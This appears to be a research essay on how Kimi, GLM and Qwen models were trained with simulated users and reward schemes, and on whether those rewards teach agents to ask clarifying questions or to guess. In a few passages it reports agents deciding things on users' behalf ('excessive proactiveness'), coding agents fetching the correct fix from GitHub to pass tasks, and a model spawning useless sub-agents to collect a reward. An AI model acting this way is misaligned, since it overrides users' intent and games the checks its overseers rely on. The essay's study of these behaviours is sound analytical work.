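Moonshot released K2.5, which can also handle images and video, in early 2026. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its fine-tuning follows K2's pipeline, but the candidate responses now come from K2, its reasoning version K2 Thinking, and in-house specialist models. K2.5 may therefore have learned some of K2's behaviour by imitation, including when it asks for clarification. The Kimi team says that the fine-tuning data trains the model to prioritise "interactive reasoning", but doesn't explain whether this means interaction with users, tools or both.

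The reinforcement learning changed more. The team now explicitly lists agentic tasks among those that receive a rule-based outcome reward. It also extended the critic idea well beyond conversation, using generative reward models, which are language models that grade responses in detail, to add to the checkable rewards for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things like documents. Grades for style and helpfulness can therefore affect agents directly, which was only a possible side effect in K2.

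Its criteria include helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail, strict instruction following and "response readiness", which the team doesn't define. If response readiness means giving the user something ready to use, a response that only asks a question would score badly on it, but a well-chosen question could still score well on helpfulness. The team also uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts, to keep the model from overfitting to one set of preferences, so no single criterion is likely to determine whether a question is rewarded.

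K2.5's training also limits response length, but this probably has little effect on whether the model asks questions, because a ten-word question adds little to pages of reasoning. In one of two alternating training phases, a correct response earns its reward only if it stays within a budget based on the lengths of earlier correct responses. The budget applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough. In a test on K2 Thinking, this method cut output by 25–30% with almost no loss in performance. Much of what it removed was repetition in the model's reasoning, such as repeated checks.

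A different part of the same report is more instructive, although it isn't about users. The team wanted K2.5 to split large jobs among several copies of itself working in parallel, but found that a model in training tends to do everything alone, even when it can delegate. So the team added a small reward for starting sub-agents. The model could then earn this reward by starting lots of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the team added another reward for finished subtasks. It reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the model was rewarded only for the result.

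Asking for clarification poses much the same problem. An agent that nearly always guesses will seldom discover that a question would have helped, but rewarding every question would teach it to ask pointless ones. The obvious counterpart would be a temporary reward for asking, with some check on whether the answer was useful. The example shows that Moonshot was willing to reward a behaviour directly when rewarding results alone didn't produce it.

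The benchmarks also changed. τ²-bench was a headline result for K2, but K2.5's main results leave it out and list mostly search and research tasks under agentic ability. This fits a shift in attention from conversations with customers to long tasks that an agent does alone, though benchmarks don't determine training.

### K3 decides for the user

By July 2026, when Moonshot released K3, long unattended work had become a selling point. The release post (Kimi, 2026) describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed and checked a small computer chip, and tests in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up programs for graphics processors. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks, and presents reliable execution of long tasks as one of its results. An agent that stops to ask a question three hours into such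 a run may wait a long time for an answer.

The release post also lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. When K3 runs into a minor problem or the user's intent is ambiguous, it "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. K2's list of limitations mentioned trouble with unclear tool definitions, but not excessive proactiveness or trouble with unclear requests.

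This is Moonshot's most direct statement about how its training affects asking for clarification, and companies don't usually invent faults in their own products. But Moonshot gives no rate at which K3 oversteps, no comparison with K2 or K2.5, and no experiment that changes the training tasks to see if the behaviour goes away. Its explanation is plausible because long tasks reward an agent for getting past obstacles and offer few chances to consult anyone, though the graders' preferences or habits inherited from earlier models could also have contributed.

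Moonshot advises putting explicit limits in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. This leaves the problem to whoever deploys the model, much as τ-bench's retail policy does by requiring the agent to get a "yes" before every return. Deployers can easily write such rules for actions they can list in advance. "Ask if the request is ambiguous" is harder to follow, because K3 would first have to notice that the customer's order contains two water bottles and treat that as a reason to stop.

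## What did GLM-4.5 reward?

Kimi K2's training seems to have involved simulated users mainly through its fine-tuning data. GLM-4.5's training also involved them in reinforcement learning, in tasks that the agent can't finish without getting information from the user. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, developed the model with Tsinghua University and released it in July 2025.

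*GLM-4.5* describes training separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then combining them into one model. The fine-tuning data includes conversations involving tools, and two rewards also apply to such conversations, one for individual tool calls and one for whole episodes. The agent has to ask some questions to earn the reward for whole episodes, but the reward for individual calls can give those same questions a zero.

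### Turning tasks into conversations

For the fine-tuning data, the team collected agent frameworks, real tool interfaces and MCP servers, and had language models simulate other tools. Language models then wrote tasks that required one or more calls to these tools. Existing language models attempted the tasks, and in the multi-step ones another language model played the user in a conversation of several rounds. Several judge agents checked whether each attempt had completed its task, and the team kept only the successful attempts.

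So the task came before the conversation. Suppose the task is "Return the glass water bottle from order 4417 and refund the credit card." An agent given all of this at once has nothing to ask. If the simulated user opens with "I'd like to return something" and holds back the rest, the agent has to ask for the order number. But the simulated user could also put the whole task in its first message, and the later rounds would then consist of progress reports and thanks. The team hasn't published the prompt or explained how the simulated user spreads the information over the conversation, so we can't tell how many questions the data contains.

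The judges checked whether the agent completed the task. As with K2, this filter would keep an episode whether the agent guessed the right bottle or asked for clarification.

### Scoring one call at a time

The team calls its first reward for tool use "step-wise rule-based" reinforcement learning. It applies to tasks with a clear procedure, for which the team annotated the correct function call at each step. The model sees the task and the earlier calls, and writes the next response. Its reward is

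R = 1 if FormatCorrect(a) and Match(a, a\*), and 0 otherwise

where a is the model's call and a\* is the reference call. Match is strict, as the function's name, its parameters and every field have to be identical to the reference.

The report illustrates its call format with a weather tool that requires a city and accepts an optional date. Suppose a user says that today is June 26, 2024, and asks, "Will it be sunny when I get to Beijing?" The user hasn't given an arrival date, but the annotator assumed June 27 and wrote the reference call for that date. Four possible responses would score as follows.

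| The model's next response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Calls the tool for Beijing on June 27 | 1 |
| Calls the tool for Beijing on June 28 | 0 |
| Calls the tool for Beijing without a date | 0 |
| Asks "When do you arrive?" | 0 |

The question scores zero because it contains no call that could match the reference. If training compares each attempt with the group average, it penalizes the question exactly as much as a wrong date. Suppose that in eight attempts at this step, the model calls the tool for June 27 three times, makes some other call three times and asks twice. The average reward is 3/8, so the three matching calls score 5/8 above average and the other five attempts score 3/8 below it. A model that doesn't know the date does better by guessing than by asking, since a guess might match.

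This probably happened less often than the example suggests. The team used the reward for tasks with clear procedures, and careful annotators would presumably avoid making up a date. When the request is complete, asking should score zero, because the agent should just make the call. Requiring an exact match also discourages the agent from inventing values, since a made-up order number is very unlikely to match the real one.

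Even perfect annotations would leave another limitation. A question is useful because of its answer, which comes in the next round, but the step-wise reward covers only the current response. Training on the next step starts from the annotated history, regardless of what the model just wrote. If the model asks "When do you arrive?", it gets no reply and never gets to make the better call that the reply would have allowed.

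### When the right step is a message

The team writes that the model's next response "can be a function call or a response to the user", but the formula covers only function calls. This is a fairly big gap for learning to ask, because when the agent should ask something, the correct next step is a message. For example, if a customer wants to return a bottle and hasn't given an order number, there is no correct call yet.

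The team may have left such steps out of this part of the training. The model would then train only on steps where a call was correct, and would never be rewarded here for asking. This could make it call tools somewhat too often, though the rest of its training might correct for that.

Or the team may have counted any message as a match when the reference was a message. This would teach the model when to talk to the user but not what to say, since "Which order is it?" and an irrelevant remark would both score 1. Under this rule, an uncertain model should write a message only if the reference is more likely to be a message than to match the model's best call. If there is a 30% chance that the reference is a message and a 50% chance that it matches the call, the model should make the call.

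A third possibility is that a reward model graded the messages. The team had such models because the step-wise training was part of a broader stage, called general RL, that also used human preferences and model-written feedback. In that case, a good question could score well, depending on what the grader rewarded. The report doesn't show which of these the team did.

Confirmation requests have the same problem. Suppose the annotated procedure is to look up an order and then file the return. A model that stops in between to ask "Shall I go ahead?" scores zero at that step, even if a domain policy like τ-bench's requires the question. It would get credit only if the annotators had included the confirmation as a separate step and the scoring method could evaluate it.

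### Scoring the whole episode

The team recognised some of these limits. It describes the step-wise tasks as "static, predetermined decision flows" in which the model can't explore or plan for itself. It therefore added what it calls end-to-end multi-turn reinforcement learning, where the model completes an entire episode before getting a score:

R = 1 if FormatCorrect(a₁, …, a_T) and TaskCompleted(I, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), and 0 otherwise

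I is the original task, each a is a function call, and each o is either a tool's output or information from the user. Either fixed rules in the environment or a language-model judge determines whether the agent completed the task.

In some of these tasks, the agent has to talk to a simulated user "to obtain complete task information". These tasks are designed so that the agent needs to ask elicitation questions, even though the reward counts only completion. Suppose the agent attempts the water bottle return eight times. In five attempts it asks for the order number and files the return correctly, and in three it makes up a number and the call fails. The average reward is 5/8, so training favours the five attempts with the question (3/8 above average) over the three without it (5/8 below).

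As with K2's rubrics, whether this extends to disambiguating questions depends on how specific the success criteria are. TaskCompleted takes the original task as an input, so a judge can compare the result with details the simulated user withheld. The team hasn't published its rules or its judge's prompt.

The formula lists the agent's function calls, the tools' outputs and what the user said, but not the agent's own messages. This may just be loose notation. If it is literal, the scorer would get the customer's reply "the glass one" without the question it answered, so it couldn't reward a well-phrased question or penalize an unnecessary one. A judge could in principle still check that the customer said "yes" before a refund, but nothing in the report indicates that it did.

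The format condition slightly favours questions. A single malformed tool call anywhere in the episode reduces the reward to zero, while a message to the user can't break the format. If 1% of an agent's calls were malformed, it would fail the condition in almost 10% of episodes with ten calls. An agent that could either ask which order the customer means or open five orders to find out would be slightly less likely to fail if it asked. The difference is very small for a model that already formats its calls well.

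### Tasks with nobody to ask

The same training also included tasks in which the user sends one message and the agent then works through several tool calls alone. The team generated some of these from MCP servers and took others from open-source collections with working environments, such as AgentGym. The agent gets no simulated user here. If it stops to ask a question, it gets no answer, and an episode that ends there scores zero. (GLM-4.5's separate training on web search and software engineering had no simulated user either.)

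A model trained on a mixture like this could learn to ask when a request leaves something out and to proceed when the request is complete. But it could instead learn to ask based on the setting. If the tasks with a simulated user mostly involve shops and airlines, and the solo tasks mostly involve files and databases, the model can earn full reward by asking whenever a task involves a shop or an airline. It might then fail to ask when someone gives it an incomplete request about a database. Checking for this would require incomplete requests in the settings where the model normally works alone. The team reports no such test and doesn't give the proportions of the two kinds of task.

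### From the experts to the main model

The team applied the step-wise reward directly to the main model, but used end-to-end training on specialized expert models. It then distilled these experts into the main model by training it to imitate what they wrote.

This avoids a weakness in K2's pipeline, where filtering helps little if the model generating the episodes seldom asks. Suppose an expert has learned through trial and error to ask in 90% of ambiguous episodes, always succeeds when it asks, and guesses right half the time otherwise. Of the episodes that pass the filter, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, include a question, compared with a third in the earlier water bottle example. The main model gets much better examples to imitate, and they reflect what the expert learned from its failures even though the failed episodes aren't in the data.

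The team also checked that tool-use episodes sampled from its experts followed the calling protocol and reached "the expected terminal states". An episode that ended with an unanswered question would presumably fail this check, so the main model would train on episodes where a question got an answer and led to a finished task, but not on ones where the agent was right to stop and wait.

The order of these steps could matter. The team describes general RL, which includes the step-wise reward, as the final stage of post-training. If the distillation came first, the main model may have already had a good habit of asking and then gone through training in which questions earned no reward. The report isn't clear about the order, and it doesn't measure how often the model asked before and after either step.

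GLM-4.5's results on τ-bench are consistent with the training having helped. It scored 79.7% on the retail tasks and 60.4% on the airline tasks, while K2 scored 73.9% and 51.2% in the same comparison. But the models differ in many other ways, and the GLM team doesn't report results for a version trained without simulated users.

### A more careful test customer

The team also changed the simulated customer, running both halves of τ-bench with what it calls an optimized user simulator, and published the prompt. The prompt keeps the rules about revealing information gradually and inventing nothing, but it is much more detailed, and some of the added detail affects what an agent gets from asking a question.

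For example, the customer has to stick to the exact terms of its instruction, so it can't accept a "similar" item when it wants the "same" one. The customer is flexible about any attribute the instruction doesn't mention, so if it wants to exchange a red item for a blue one and no size is specified, it will take any size.

The other changes concern when the conversation ends. The customer must continue until it has stated all its requirements and the agent has completed everything correctly. If an agent forgets the second of two exchanges, the customer should notice and say so, so the agent has less need to ask "Is there anything else?" The reminder doesn't help if the agent has already returned the wrong bottle.

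These changes are reasonable, given how often simulated customers make mistakes. But they probably make the test easier, and we can't tell by how much because the team gives no scores with the original prompt. It's also unclear whether the simulated users in training followed similar rules. If they did, GLM-4.5 learned to deal with customers who are unusually patient and never forget their goal.

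### GLM-5 turns to engineering

GLM-4.5's successor, GLM-5, came out in February 2026. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model's reinforcement learning covered first reasoning, then agent tasks, then general abilities. The agent tasks are software engineering, work in a computer terminal, and searches that combine several web pages, with a separate pipeline for making slides. *GLM-5* describes no simulated user in any of these tasks and doesn't mention either of GLM-4.5's function-calling rewards. The fine-tuning data still covers tool calling and general-purpose agents, so it may well still include some conversations with simulated users.

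The team now keeps fine-tuning episodes that contain mistakes but masks the mistaken parts, so that the model reads them without learning to produce them. This could help the model learn to ask for clarification. Suppose an agent starts to exchange the wrong chair, gets an error, and then asks the customer which chair they meant. A filter for flawless episodes would discard this one, but with masking the model can learn the question and the recovery without learning the bad guess. The team presents masking as a way to teach error correction in coding and agent tasks, and doesn't mention questions to users.

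The final training step could also bring back habits that the model had lost along the way. Earlier versions of the model act as teachers, and each piece of text that the model writes gets the score

A = log(π_teacher / π_model)

where the two π's are the probabilities that the teacher and the current model give to that text. If an earlier version would have asked "Which one?" with probability 0.4 and the current model would do so with probability 0.1, the score is log 4, which is positive, and training makes the question more likely. But this works only on the prompts in the mixture, which the team drew from the teachers' own reinforcement learning. If those prompts contain few incomplete requests, a lost habit of asking has little chance to return.

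The GLM-5 team removed ambiguity from much of its training and testing material. It added the necessary requirements to software tasks so that the model's solution would agree with the tests, and rejected search questions with more than one valid answer. It also built an internal test called ToolCall-Badcase from 200 tool-calling failures that real users had reported. Each case has one correct call, so a model that asked a question instead would presumably get no credit. The team also reviewed and rewrote the cases to remove ambiguity. This makes grading reliable, but some of the original failures may have been cases where the agent should have asked for clarification, and the rewriting would have turned them into cases where it should act.

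For τ²-bench, the team again adjusted the simulated customer, mainly to stop it from ending conversations too early. The retail prompt also has a new rule that when the agent offers options, the customer must restate its instruction instead of picking one. For example, if the instruction says that a parcel should go to the same address as a pending order, and the agent asks, "Elm Street or Oak Avenue?", a real customer would usually just say "Elm Street". The simulated customer replies that it should be the same as the pending order, and the agent has to look that up. The rule keeps the customer from spoiling the test by accidentally picking the wrong option, but it also makes such questions less useful, because the agent has to work out the answer itself.

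GLM-5 scored 89.7% on τ²-bench with these changes, compared with 87.4% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. So the shift towards engineering tasks doesn't seem to have made it worse at dealing with simulated customers, at least when those customers follow the revised prompts.

### Later versions

GLM-5.2 changed how training assigns credit. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the group of attempts with a single attempt and a second model that predicts how well the episode will turn out. The credit for the end of each action depends partly on

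δ = r + γV(next action) − V(this action)

where r is any immediate reward, γ is a discount for later rewards, and V is the predicted outcome. If the method were applied to conversations, this could suit clarifying questions. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 50% when the agent asks which bottle and 90% once the customer has answered. With no immediate reward and no discount, δ is 0.4, so the question gets credit for the improvement even if the episode later fails for some other reason. Hou and colleagues tested the method on programming and maths, where the agent hears back from software and not from a person, so they provide no evidence on whether it has this effect.

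Less is public about what the newer models were trained on. NVIDIA's model card for GLM-5.2 lists the collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed, and doesn't list τ²-bench among its benchmarks. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), a news report, describes training in simulated developer workstations with programming challenges that AI agents had built. The newest version, GLM-5.4, adds vision and stronger coding, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

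## Did Qwen3 train with a simulated user?

Qwen3's developers don't mention a simulated user. Alibaba released this family of open-weight models in spring 2025, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers its agent training in two sentences. The Qwen team trained the model to call tools through the proper interfaces and let it carry out complete multi-turn interactions with "real environment execution feedback".

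A turn could be a message from a user, but it could equally be a tool call and its result, and "execution feedback" sounds more like feedback from software than from a person. The wording doesn't rule out a simulated user, but it's weak evidence for one. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the report for the claim that Qwen3-32B had reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use data, but the report's account of post-training doesn't state this. Lyu and Wang have also published from Alibaba, so they may know more than the report contains, but they cite only the report. Even if they are right, synthetic tool-use data can consist of invented tools and tasks without a simulated user.

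The rest of Qwen3's post-training offered few chances to learn to ask for clarification. The team first trained the model on problems in maths, code, logic and science, leaving out any whose answers it couldn't easily check. It then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 more problems with checkable answers. Next, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included translation, creative writing and role-playing. The team doesn't list conversations involving tools as part of that mixture, though Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 both trained on them at this stage.

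### What the rewards could do to a question

The agent training is part of the last stage, General RL, which covers more than 20 kinds of task. The team used three types of reward in that stage but doesn't specify which applied to the agent tasks.

One type is a fixed rule, which for an agent task might check the final state of the environment, as τ-bench does. Such a rule would reward asking for a missing order number only if a simulated user was there to answer, and the same is true of GLM-4.5's whole-episode training.

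For the second type, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the response with a reference answer. This allows more variation in wording than GLM-4.5's exact match, but it may still penalize clarifying questions. Suppose a customer asks to return "the water bottle" and the reference is "I've returned the steel bottle." The judge would probably mark "The steel one or the glass one?" as wrong. If the reference's writer had noticed the ambiguity and written that question instead, the judge would reward asking rather than guessing.

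The third type of reward needs no reference answer. The team trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to score responses, partly to make Qwen3 more engaging and helpful. A good question can score well if the people who supplied the preferences liked such questions. But if they compared single replies without seeing what a question led to, questions were at the same disadvantage as with Kimi K2's critic.

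### How the smaller models learned

Only the two largest of the eight Qwen3 models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, went through all these stages. The team trained the other six by distillation, which took about a tenth of the computing time. Each smaller model first learned from responses that larger models had written. It then wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B by reducing the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

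To see what this does to a habit of asking, suppose a model can only ask or act. If the small model asks with probability p and its teacher with probability q, the divergence is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, this is about 0.15. It falls to zero only when the student also asks one time in ten. The formula doesn't include whether the extra questions were useful. If the teacher asked more often than the student, the same process would make the student ask more.

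A small Qwen3 model could therefore have picked up a tendency to ask for clarification or to guess without being scored on either. As with GLM-5's final training step, this depends on whether the prompts included incomplete requests. The team doesn't describe the prompts or report how often any of the models ask.

### Later Qwen releases

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a programming agent in much more detail and mentions a "user simulator", which is another agent that checks the model's responses. When the model proposes code or a command, the simulator tries to run it as a user would, looks at any errors, and judges whether the response moves the task forward. The Qwen team used this to filter fine-tuning data. As described, the simulator tests answers and doesn't reply to questions. A response that only asks something gives it nothing to run, so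 the filter may well have removed many clarifying questions.

Other parts of the pipeline also favour acting. The team used a quality-checking agent to remove ambiguous tasks. The team also ranked candidate responses with a judge model, and reports that fine-tuning on the rankings made the model more proactive, including in "driving task completion". In reinforcement learning on software tasks, the team rewarded the model for finishing the task and penalised it for exceeding a maximum number of turns.

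Agents that lacked information had to find it without asking anyone. Some found ways to download the correct fix from GitHub, until the team blocked this. The model may still have learned from some real clarifying questions, since part of its data came from real-world sessions with varied user interactions.

Alibaba has been vaguer about its general models. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5, a series from February 2026, mentions reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. Some of these environments might contain simulated customers, but the phrase could equally describe software sandboxes. Alibaba Cloud's April announcement, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, doesn't describe the training method. It mentions a simulated user only in a note on testing, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the customer in τ³-bench. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the next large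 open-weight model, includes a graph of the model's score rising from 0.474 to 0.725 during training in reinforcement learning environments. This suggests Alibaba still relies on this kind of training, but it doesn't show whether the environments included simulated users who could answer the model's questions.

The newest generation is Qwen4. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept the flagship's weights closed. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the company released a smaller model's weights in December. Anyone can use open weights to measure how often a model asks for clarification, but not to find out whether it was trained with simulated users.

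### AgenticQwen's practice episodes

One team at Alibaba has documented training with simulated users in *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They wanted small, cheap models for routine jobs such as booking flights. They applied further reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Qwen team had trained by distillation.

Qwen3-235B writes the tasks for these episodes, plays the user, simulates the tool results and grades the agent. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model family may introduce bias. For example, the model may misread an instruction the same way when it plays the user and when it grades the agent, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

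The reward is the share of a task's subgoals that the agent completes, so a wrong guess loses the agent less reward than in τ-bench or GLM-4.5. Suppose returning a water bottle has three subgoals: find the order, check that the shop will take the bottle back, and return the glass bottle. An agent that does the first two and then returns the steel bottle scores 2/3, where an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero. Asking "The steel one or the glass one?" would still raise the agent's score, but only by 1/3.

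The tasks become harder after each round of training. A simple workflow might be to look up a flight, book it and confirm. Qwen3-235B turns this into a tree by adding branches for other circumstances, such as looking for a high-speed train if the flight is sold out. The pipeline then picks a branch and builds a task around it. It tells the tool simulator that the flight is sold out, has the simulated user say "I must arrive in Beijing tonight", and gives the agent written rules that cover the new case. Lyu and colleagues keep a task only if a strong model can solve it by following the intended branch.

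Their prompt for growing these trees does allow for questions, since each branch can have the agent proceed, clarify, refuse or transfer the user to a human. In the prompt's example of a purchase, the agent should ask for clarification if the user's ID or the item's ID is missing, and place the order only if the user confirms. It should transfer the user in ambiguous cases that need human judgement. A choice between two bottles may not be difficult enough to require a transfer, but the example doesn't instruct the agent to ask which of two items the user means.

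The expected answers used for grading also seem to leave out the questions. A second prompt turns each branch into a task with an expected path, which lists tool calls and their results but no messages to the user. The grader checks subgoals against this path, so an agent probably gets no credit for asking a question, only for the calls that the user's answer makes possible.

### A claim the agent should check

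Lyu and colleagues also make the tasks harder by having some simulated users push the agent towards a wrong action. In their example, an airline gives gold members cash for a delay and standard members a voucher. A standard member tells the agent, "I should get cash compensation."

The paper doesn't list the subgoals for this task, but suppose there are three: confirm the delay, look up the customer's membership, and issue the voucher. After confirming the delay, the agent could do any of the following.

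| What the agent does next | Subgoals completed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pays cash | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Asks "Are you a gold member?", hears "yes" and pays cash | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Looks up the membership and issues a voucher | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Asks, hears "yes", looks it up anyway and issues a voucher | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The correct response is to check the record. Asking the customer doesn't help, because the airline already has the answer and this customer has a reason to give the wrong one. Training on such tasks should teach an agent to verify what users tell it, which is useful in customer service because customers are often honestly mistaken about their own accounts.

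With the water bottle, however, no record contains the customer's preference, so the agent can only find out by asking. A well-trained agent would look up facts and ask about preferences, but it needs practice with both to learn when to do each. If most of the difficult episodes involve a user who is wrong or lying, the agent might instead learn that talking to users is generally a poor way to get information.

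At least one of the generated tasks seems to require the agent both to ask the user for information and to check what the user says. A basketball coach wants to nominate a player for an All-State team and update the player's profile. The player's grades are too low and he has a disciplinary hold, but the coach insists that the academic office has approved him. The agent should refuse the nomination but still update the profile. All five tools take an ID rather than a name, and the opening request contains no ID, so the agent has to ask the simulated user, who knows the IDs, before it can look anything up.

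It could also make up the player's ID. The tool simulator might accept an invented ID, because the database state it receives, as printed in the paper, contains the player's grades and statistics but not his ID.

### Where the first tasks came from

AgenticQwen's first round used tasks from SynthAgent, the training method in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. The AgenticQwen paper, by Lyu and colleagues, describes these as simple tasks in which the user's intent is explicit, such as "Book a flight ticket to Beijing". But *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* describes tasks that withhold information on purpose.

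Lyu and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to make 15,096 tasks. The model first writes a detailed workflow, then rewrites it as a vague request and moves the important details into a hidden instruction. One request is "The checkout service is returning 500 errors again. Can you investigate and fix it?" Only the simulated user is told that version 2.1 has just gone live and that the system is running out of memory.

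They did this mainly to keep the agent learning. If a request spells out every step, all attempts at the task look much alike and score about the same, so training has little to compare. They express this as a bound on the size of the average update to the model:

‖E[∇log π · A]‖ ≤ √E[‖∇log π‖²] · √Var(A)

Here π is the probability the model gives to an action, ∇log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and A is how much better the action turns out than average. When every attempt does equally well, the variance of A is close to zero, and so is the update. Hiding details from the agent makes some attempts better than others, because the agent has to work out what to ask.

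SynthAgent also rewards the questions directly:

R = 0 if the agent does anything forbidden, and (S + Q)/2 otherwise

S is the share of subgoals completed, and Q is the share of required interactions with the user that took place. In one task, the agent makes a newsletter for an elderly person. The rubric has seven subgoals and five required interactions, such as getting a link to a photo and asking about audience and tone. Each required interaction is worth 1/10 of the reward, and each subgoal is worth 1/14. The reward is zero if the agent transcribes a voice message without confirming that it lasts no more than 90 seconds.

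This is a much stronger incentive to ask than anything documented for Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 or Qwen3 itself, but it has weaknesses. The formula doesn't penalize needless questions, although a limit of 16 turns discourages too many. The list of required interactions comes from four attempts at the task by Qwen3-235B, so it is unlikely to include a question that Qwen3-235B never asked. In the episode that the paper prints, the user's opening message reminds the agent to ask for clarification if required parameters are missing. An agent that learned to ask with such a reminder might ask less without it.

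To test what the missing information contributes, Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the full workflows, with no user to question. It scored 35.3% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and 22.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 57.2% and 34.5% for the version that had to ask. A model trained only on maths and search problems did about as well as the one with full workflows, so most of the benefit of the tool-use tasks came from hiding the details and having the agent talk to a user. The experiment changed both at once and included no version without Q in the reward, so it can't show whether rewarding questions directly made a difference.

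AgenticQwen may have dropped that part of the reward, since Lyu and colleagues describe its score as the share of subgoals completed and don't mention required interactions. Its first tasks still left out details the agent needed, but if that part was dropped, asking for them would have raised the reward only when the answers helped the agent complete more subgoals.

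## When does an outcome reward teach asking?

Scoring only the result of an episode can still produce an agent that asks questions. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) say it is uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can teach this consistently. A small calculation shows when such rewards should teach an agent to ask.

### Eight attempts at a train booking

Group-relative training, which compares each attempt at a task with the group average, gives attempt i the credit

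Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and K is the number of attempts. Positive credit makes the choices in an attempt more likely, and negative credit makes them less likely. The formulas in *Kimi K2* and *GLM-4.5* both contain this difference between an attempt's reward and the group's mean.

Suppose a user writes "Book me a seat on the 9:15 to Leeds" and leaves out the date. The simulated user's hidden instruction names one of four possible dates, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. In four of its eight attempts, the agent asks for the date and the simulated user answers. In the other four, it guesses. Once it has the right date, it completes the booking correctly 90% of the time. A correct booking scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

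Asking earns 0.9 on average, and guessing earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The group's mean is 0.5625, so attempts that ask get an average credit of +0.3375 and attempts that guess get −0.3375. Training therefore makes asking more likely, although the score doesn't directly reward it.

In any single group, each reward is 0 or 1, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a question that led to a correct booking. But most guesses are wrong, so guessing gets a lower reward than asking on average.

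The table changes one condition at a time, with half the attempts still asking.

| Condition | Asking earns | Not asking earns | Credit for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date missing, four equally likely dates | 0.9 | 0.225 | +0.3375 |
| Date already in the request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Date already in the request, each question costs 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.9 | −0.025 |
| Date missing, nobody answers and the episode ends | 0 | 0.225 | −0.1125 |
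| Date missing, one date is right 95% of the time | 0.9 | 0.855 | +0.0225 |

When the request already gives the date, asking for it doesn't change the outcome reward, so the reward doesn't discourage an agent's habit of asking pointless questions. A small penalty per question does discourage it.

The strength of the reason depends on how the algorithm calculates credit. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, give a common version of the rule that also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, and the four with a question lose 0.05 each. The standard deviation is 0.025, so the credits become −1 for asking and +1 for not asking. If instead the four attempts with a question succeeded and the four guesses failed, the credits would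 be the same size with the signs reversed. A small penalty for asking can therefore affect the credits as much as the difference between success and failure.

The last row could represent a commuter who nearly always travels the next day. Asking is still slightly better, but a penalty of 0.05 per question would make guessing the better choice. Guessing is often reasonable here, and a human assistant who knew the commuter might stop asking too. It is less reasonable if the other 5% of requests end in tickets that can't be used.

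### When no attempt asks

If the agent guesses in all eight attempts, there is no question for training to reinforce. Lucky guesses get positive credit, but this only pushes the agent towards the date that was right in that task. Over many tasks with evenly spread dates, these pushes roughly cancel out. In about 13% of such groups, all eight bookings fail, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

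An agent that asks 1% of the time is only slightly better off, because only about 8% of its groups of eight contain a question. A single question among seven guesses gets a large credit, +0.59 on average, because guessing keeps the group's mean low. Asking can therefore increase even when it starts out rare, but it increases slowly at first, and training may end before it becomes common.

The GLM team ran into the same obstacle in maths. In an experiment with a smaller model, the team switched to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512. The model kept improving, while a version that stayed on moderately difficult problems did not. A developer could look for rare clarifying questions in the same way, since an agent that asks in 1% of attempts would ask in about five out of 512.

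Selecting tasks by difficulty can also remove those that require the agent to ask a question. According to *Kimi K2*, the team chose maths, science and logic problems of moderate difficulty, based on how often the fine-tuned model solved them. Suppose a developer applied the same filter to customer-service tasks and measured difficulty with an agent that never asks for an order number. The agent would fail every task that needed one, and the filter would discard those tasks as too hard, even though the agent could have solved them by asking.

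### When nobody can answer

An agent can learn to ask in some tasks and not in others, as long as it can tell them apart. Suppose it can't. It sees a lot of requests that look like the train booking, and only a share f of them come with a simulated user who can answer. In the rest, a question ends the episode with a score of zero. Asking then earns 0.9f on average, while guessing earns 0.225 whether or not anyone is there. Asking pays only if

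0.9f > 0.225, which means f > 0.25

So asking earns more reward than guessing only if someone answers in more than a quarter of these requests. The agent's 90% accuracy cancels out, so the threshold is the chance of guessing the right date. It would be 50% with two possible dates and 95% for the commuter. A penalty of 0.05 per question would raise the threshold in the original example from 25% to about 31%.

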